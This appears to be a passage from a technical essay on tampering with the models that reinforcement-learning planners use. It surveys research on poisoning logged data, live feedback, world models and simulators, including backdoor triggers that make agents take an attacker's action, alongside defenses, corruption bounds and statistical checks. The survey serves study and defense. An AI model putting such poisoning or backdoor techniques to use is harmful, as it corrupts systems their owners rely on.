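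The planner's search weakens this objection because it favors policies whose gain the model overstates. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) describes a similar danger when the data are fixed. A policy may visit states and actions with few observations, where the model's errors are large and accumulate from step to step. A set whose radius depends on n makes such actions less attractive, because rarely tried rows get a larger radius.

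Worst-case planning also needs no probabilities for the models in the set, which helps when nobody knows how likely a shift is, or when one failure would be ruinous, as with the second machine. For a machine whose breakdowns are cheap and frequent, a percentile criterion or ordinary planning with more data is usually better.

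## Where tampering can enter and how to limit it

An uncertainty set gives little protection once an attacker has moved its center, so the owner of a planner also needs to know where somebody could alter the model. A transition table usually starts as a log of the real process. A program turns the log into a table, someone stores the table or passes it on, and a planner computes a policy that then runs on the real process. Each point requires something different from an attacker:

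| Entry point | What the attacker must control | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Logged data | Some recorded rewards or next states | The record and how the planner estimates its model |
| Live feedback | The rewards or next states that a learner receives | The true process, or enough learners to study it |
| Stored table | The file | The table itself |
| Learned model or simulator | The version that users download | How users will plan or train with it |
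| Real process | Something that affects the next state | Which states and actions matter |

### Logged data

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studies a planner that estimates its model from a fixed record and then maximizes discounted reward. The attacker can read the whole record, knows how the planner turns it into a model, and can change the recorded rewards but not the states or actions. If every action appears at least once in every state, the attacker can make the planner choose any target policy. In the smallest example, an agent can stay in its state for a reward of 1 or move to the other state for a reward of 0. Swapping these rewards in the record's four entries makes the planner move at every step.

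Ma and colleagues also bound how much an attacker must change the rewards. The total change may have to grow with the number of records, but the largest change to a single reward does not. Collecting more records therefore does not protect against someone who can edit all of them, although it does dilute a fixed number of false ones.

The same reasoning applies to recorded next states. Suppose the log contains 1,000 trials of gentle running, 50 of which ended in a breakdown. If 11 of the other trials are falsely recorded as breakdowns, the estimated failure probability rises to 0.061 and the planner switches to hard running, provided the other two rows are correct. With 10,000 trials, just over 100 false entries are needed to cause the same switch.

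Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, alter next states in the data used to train a world model, a neural network that takes the place of a transition table by predicting the next state from the current state and action. The victim starts with a model trained on a million clean transitions and updates it with 5,000 new ones. The attacker may alter up to a tenth of these new transitions and, in the main experiments, knows the network and its weights.

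In a simulated task where a dog-like robot runs, the planned attack reduced the average return from 637 to 478, while a random version reduced it only to 607. But in a task where a robot arm pushes an object, the random version did more harm, reducing the return from 1,784 to 1,476, while the planned attack reduced it only to 1,641.

Two standard defenses failed against this attack. One adds up prediction errors along a trajectory and raises an alarm when the total is too high. In the pushing task, it detected the attack hardly better than chance, although it often caught a less cautious version. The other defense discards the records with the largest prediction errors before training. In a walking task, it made the attack stronger, perhaps because it discarded clean records. The altered models predicted less accurately once in use, with a relative error of 0.171 instead of 0.080 in the pushing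 task, so monitoring could reveal the problem, but only after the planner had started to act on the model.

### Live feedback

When a learner builds its model while acting, an attacker has no finished table to edit but can alter the feedback the learner receives. In the online setting of Rakhsha and colleagues, the attacker knows the true process but not the learner's algorithm. The attacker intervenes only when the learner takes a non-target action, replacing the reward and next state with ones from an altered process in which the target policy outperforms every other policy by a margin ε.

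The attack turns the learner's own efficiency against it. Regret is the best possible gain times the number of steps T, minus the reward collected. In the altered process, each non-target action adds at least ε/μ_max to the regret, where μ_max is the largest share of time that any neighbor of the target policy spends in the state where the two differ. Adding up the evaluation equation over T steps shows that these additions total at most the regret plus the span of the target policy's bias h†. The expected share of steps with a non-target action is therefore at most

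μ_max (expected regret + sp(h†)) / (εT).

Rakhsha and colleagues state this bound with twice the largest absolute bias, which is never smaller than the span, in place of the span. If the attack is measured by the sum of all its changes, the average change per step is at most this share times the largest change to any one state-action pair. Both the share and the average change go to zero for a learner whose regret grows more slowly than T.

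Suppose the target policy for the machine is hard running, with a margin of 0.1. The attacker then has to make gentle running fail with probability 0.068, which is a row error of 0.036, and μ_max is 0.88. If the learner's regret after 100,000 steps is 1,000, it has run the machine gently in at most 9 percent of them, and the average change to the transition row is at most 0.0032 per step.

The experiments used the same four-state chain and nine-state navigation task as the attacks on planners. With UCRL, an average-reward learning algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of time steps, the share of non-target actions and the average amount of tampering both kept falling. With a Q-learning agent that always explored at a fixed rate, both leveled off. When the attack also altered the target policy's own rewards and transitions, the total amount of tampering grew in proportion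 to time, because the attacker had to keep making changes after the learner had adopted the target policy.

*Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* removes the assumption that the attacker knows the process. Many learners take turns in the same environment while the attacker watches and changes only the rewards they see. The attacker gives the first few learners rewards unrelated to their actions, which leads them to try everything. The attacker then uses their experience to estimate the process with error bounds, much as a robust planner does, and chooses a reward change that works for every model within those bounds.

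The number of learners needed for this study phase grows only logarithmically with the total number of learners, so the phase's cost per learner becomes negligible as the total grows. After this phase, the bound on the attacker's cost for each non-target action is higher than a fully informed attacker's by at most an amount chosen in advance. The proof requires that the learners be efficient and that every policy visit every state. An owner who knows what the rewards should look like could also notice the meaningless ones.

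### Stored models and simulators

A stored table is the easiest target, as the earlier attacks on the maintenance file show. Learned models are harder to alter precisely, but their users can't inspect them row by row. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who controls only a world model that others download and combine with their own goals, data and planner. The altered model behaves almost normally until a chosen visual pattern, the trigger, appears in the camera image. Its predictions then make the attacker's action look best, so the user's planner selects it.

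In the strongest settings, the attack controlled every step in which the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the models kept at least about 75 percent of normal task success and passed the usual checks on clean data. Moderate retraining on clean data did not remove the hidden behavior, and retraining strong enough to remove it badly damaged normal performance. A detector could recognize the trigger but could not give the controller an alternative action. The attacker has to know the general type of planner, because an attack built for one type does not automatically work on another.

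*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) places the attacker one step earlier, as the developer of a simulator that others use to train agents. This attacker neither sees nor changes the rewards. When a trigger appears during training and the agent chooses the attacker's action, the simulator instead carries out an action the agent would have chosen without the trigger, so the choice does no harm. If the agent chooses anything else, the simulator makes it act at random for a while. Random actions reduce the agent's reward in almost any useful task, so it learns to choose the attacker's action whenever it sees the trigger. The simulator's physics stays correct and only the link between the chosen action and the executed one changes, so testing the physics alone would not reveal the attack.

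### The real process

An attacker who interferes with the process itself makes the stored transition table out of date without altering it. If the interference is permanent, the planner needs a new table. If the attacker acts only some of the time, the planner can include those actions in the model. Ružejnikov and Guy (2026) do this with value iteration in *Robust sequential decision-making in adversarial environments*. Their transition row depends on both the planner's action and the adversary's, and the planner counts past adversary actions to estimate how likely each one is in each state.

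Suppose a saboteur sometimes interferes with the machine, raising the failure probability of gentle running from 0.05 to 0.10. If this happens in a fraction w of steps, the average failure probability is 0.05 + 0.05w. Hard running becomes the better policy once w exceeds 0.2, so the owner needs to know both how often the saboteur acts and how much damage each act does.

In a simulated game with discounted rewards, this planner did better than Q-learning, which uses no model. But the method assumes that the planner sees the adversary's action after each step, and the researchers acknowledge that real attackers often hide. Their value equation also uses the value of the best reply to each adversary action and then averages over those actions, although the planner has to move before it knows the adversary's action. The computed values can therefore be too high.

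Researchers carried out all these attacks themselves, and almost all the evidence consists of proofs and simulations. The exception is a test by Rathbun and colleagues in which a small wheeled robot, trained in an altered simulator, accelerated into a collision when it saw the trigger. None of these papers documents an attack on a planner in real use. *TRAP*, a May 2026 paper on attacks that act while a world model is planning, describes the security of model-based learning as relatively underexplored, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence of safety.

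### Inferring the true rewards from poisoned ones

A planner that receives only altered rewards can still learn something from them if it knows how the attacker chooses its changes. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker makes the smallest change that gives the target policy a required margin over competing policies. Such an attacker lowers each strong competitor only until it trails by exactly that margin. Competitors that trail by exactly the margin are therefore suspect, because their true rewards may be higher.

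The defense considers every reward table that the attacker could have altered to produce the observed one, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. If the attacker minimizes the Euclidean size of the change, the true rewards must equal the observed rewards plus a nonnegative multiple of a known vector for each suspicious competing policy. This vector is the share of time the competing policy spends on each state-action pair minus the target policy's share. The defense can therefore find its policy with a linear program. That policy's true reward is at least as high as its reward under the observed table.

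In one example with a single state, the best action really earns 10 and the target action earns 3. After the attack, two actions trail the target by exactly the margin. The defense chooses among these three at random and earns 7.33 on average. A second example uses the four-state chain with a discount factor of 0.99. The scores are discounted rewards multiplied by 1 − γ:

| Policy | Score under the true rewards | Score under the poisoned rewards |
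|---|---|---|
| Truly optimal | 0.34 | −0.03 |
| Target (always go right) | −0.42 | 0.11 |
| Defense | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The defense policy differs from the target policy only in the third state, where it goes left with probability 0.94. This change recovers more than half of the loss the attack would have caused.

With average reward, the same linear program produces a policy that runs the machine hard in 53 percent of working steps. If an attacker has altered the rewards to promote hard running, this policy cuts the owner's loss from 0.130 to 0.076 per step.

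The guarantee depends heavily on what the defender knows about the attacker. If the attacker could be minimizing anything, no defense has a guarantee. If the attacker minimizes the largest single change, which is the measure Rakhsha and colleagues prefer for attacks on planners, some poisoned tables contain too little information for any guarantee. The defender also has to supply an upper limit on the attacker's margin. If the limit is too low, the defense returns the target policy. If it is too high and nobody has attacked, the defense may give up reward without any benefit. An attacker who knows the limit can exceed it by making a larger change.

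The defense does not carry over directly to altered transitions. Its linear program uses the share of time that each policy spends in each state, which it calculates from the transition table, so a false table produces false shares. The possible true reward tables form a simple set because rewards affect a policy's score linearly, but transition probabilities change the shares themselves, so the possible true transition tables are harder to describe. Even if an attacker edits only the gentle row, a defender cannot recover the true failure probability from the altered row, because the attacker would raise it to just over 0.06 whether the true value was 0.05 or 0.01.

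### Tolerating a limited amount of corruption

Other methods make no assumption about the attacker's aim and instead limit the total interference. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* defines the corruption at one step as the largest relative change in the probability of any possible next state. The total over all steps must not exceed a budget C. The adversary may not create transitions that are impossible in the true process.

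*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) is an early method that allows corrupted transitions as well as rewards. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) improves the dependence on the budget and does not need to know C in advance. For a process with a finite table, its regret after T rounds grows like

√T + C,

apart from factors that depend on the process. According to *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026), Wu and co-authors proved a matching lower bound, so no method can avoid the term C in general.

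Dividing by T gives a loss per round of about 1/√T + C/T. If the corruption ends, its effect fades as T grows. If it continues at a constant rate, C grows in proportion to T and the second term never shrinks. For example, permanently raising the failure probability of gentle running from 0.05 to 0.06, a relative change of 0.2, adds 0.2 to C at every gentle step. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the machine's two policies differ by only 0.013 per step, so the guarantee is useless here. These methods are suitable when someone tampers with a sensor occasionally, but not when a row is always false.

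If an adversary can change every transition at will, learning becomes much harder. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* cites a result that, with S states and A actions, the lowest possible regret over K episodes of H steps is about √((SA)^H K) when the learner is compared with policies that include those with memory. With two states, two actions and ten steps, (SA)^H is about a million, so the learner needs more than a million episodes before this bound falls below one unit of regret per episode.

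Tolerating corrupted rewards is a different problem from tolerating corrupted transitions. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), an adversary replaces some of the observed rewards with arbitrary numbers, but the next states are genuine. An absurd reward stands out from the others, but a false breakdown in a maintenance log looks exactly like a real one, so the planner cannot discard it as an outlier.

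A planner that estimates probabilities by counting records can still calculate how many false records it can tolerate without changing its choice. If somebody has altered up to k of the n records for each row, each estimated probability is off by at most k/n. The planner chooses gentle running when 4q − 5f > m, where q, f and m are the estimated probabilities of failure under hard running, failure under gentle running, and repair. False records can change the difference between the two sides by at most 10k/n. The true difference is 0.05, so the choice stays the same if fewer than 5 in every 1,000 records of each row are false and the remaining sampling error is negligible.

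### Checking a table before using it

The simplest check is a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single entry of the file. The owner should compute the hash when engineers approve the table, store it separately, and compare it with a newly computed hash before each planning run. This detects later edits to the file, but not a false log or a downloaded model that was malicious from the start.

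The zeros in a transition table need a separate check. An engineer can list the possible transitions without looking at the table, then confirm that none of them has probability zero in it. A new zero in an updated file needs an explanation, because it may remove a rare failure from the model.

For the other entries, the sensitivity of the chosen policy's gain can be misleading. If an attacker has altered the gentle row so that the planner chooses hard running, the chosen policy never uses that row, and its gain doesn't depend on the false entry. The owner should instead calculate how much each entry would have to change before the planner chose a different policy.

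The margin between the best and second-best policies shows how fragile the choice is. A small margin is a reason to check the rows that decide it, but a large one doesn't prove that the model is unaltered, since an attacker can build in any feasible margin. The owner can make tampering harder by keeping the current policy unless a new one leads by some minimum amount. An attacker who edits only the gentle row has to record a failure probability of 0.102 to give hard running a lead of 0.5. However, the owner also rejects real improvements smaller than the minimum, such as the machine's 0.130.

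### How many observations reveal an altered row

To test a row, the owner needs observations that did not come from the same log, such as repair invoices or a new trial. Let N(s') be the number of times that next state s' followed in n trials. The likelihood-ratio statistic is

G = 2 Σ N(s') ln[ N(s') / (n P-hat(s')) ],

where P-hat is the row in the file. If the row is correct, has two possible next states and n is large, G exceeds 3.84 only 5 percent of the time. A transition that the file lists as impossible makes G infinite, so one reliable observation of it is enough to reject the row.

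Suppose gentle running really fails with probability 0.05, but the file gives 0.06. Each trial then adds only about 0.0019 to G on average. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the owner needs about

n = [ (1.96 √(0.06 × 0.94) + 0.84 √(0.05 × 0.95)) / 0.01 ]² ≈ 4,200

trials. The machine has to run for about 4,600 steps to provide them, because it is under repair for part of the time. This calculation treats 0.06 as an exact number. If the owner compares two records instead, each needs about 8,200 trials.

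Yet 0.06 is the very value at which the planner's choice changes. The other alterations that bring the two policies level need different amounts of data:

| Alteration | Trials needed of each altered row |
|---|---|
| Repair succeeds: 0.50 to 0.55 | 780 |
| Gentle running fails: 0.05 to 0.06 | 4,200 |
| Hard running fails: 0.20 to 0.1875 | 7,800 |
| All three, by 0.005 each | 14,000 |

The last line assumes one joint test of all three rows. The attack with the smallest row error is also the hardest to detect. Larger margins make detection easier. If the attacker edits only the gentle row, a margin of 0.1 reduces the number of trials needed for detection from 4,200 to about 1,400, and a margin of 0.5 reduces it to about 220.

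Testing many rows requires a stricter threshold. With 1,000 correct rows and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, about 50 rows would fail by chance. Keeping the chance of any false alarm near 5 percent raises the number of trials needed for the gentle row from 4,200 to about 13,000. It is therefore better to test only the few rows that can change the decision.

Comparing the realized average reward with the predicted one is easier than testing the row directly, because the owner already has the accounts, but it is less sensitive. If the file lists 0.1875 for hard running, the predicted average reward is 7.273 and the real one is 7.143. Random breakdowns make the average reward vary so much that detecting this gap takes about 17,600 steps, compared with about 10,900 for a direct test. The comparison also cannot detect an attack that edited only the gentle row.

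The owner then has to run the machine gently to find the false entry. Even if the file is right, the owner can expect to lose nothing by doing this for 4,600 steps, because both policies have the same predicted gain at the recorded failure probability of 0.06. If the test rejects the row, a changed hash suggests that the file was altered, while an unchanged one suggests that the original log was wrong or that the machine has changed.
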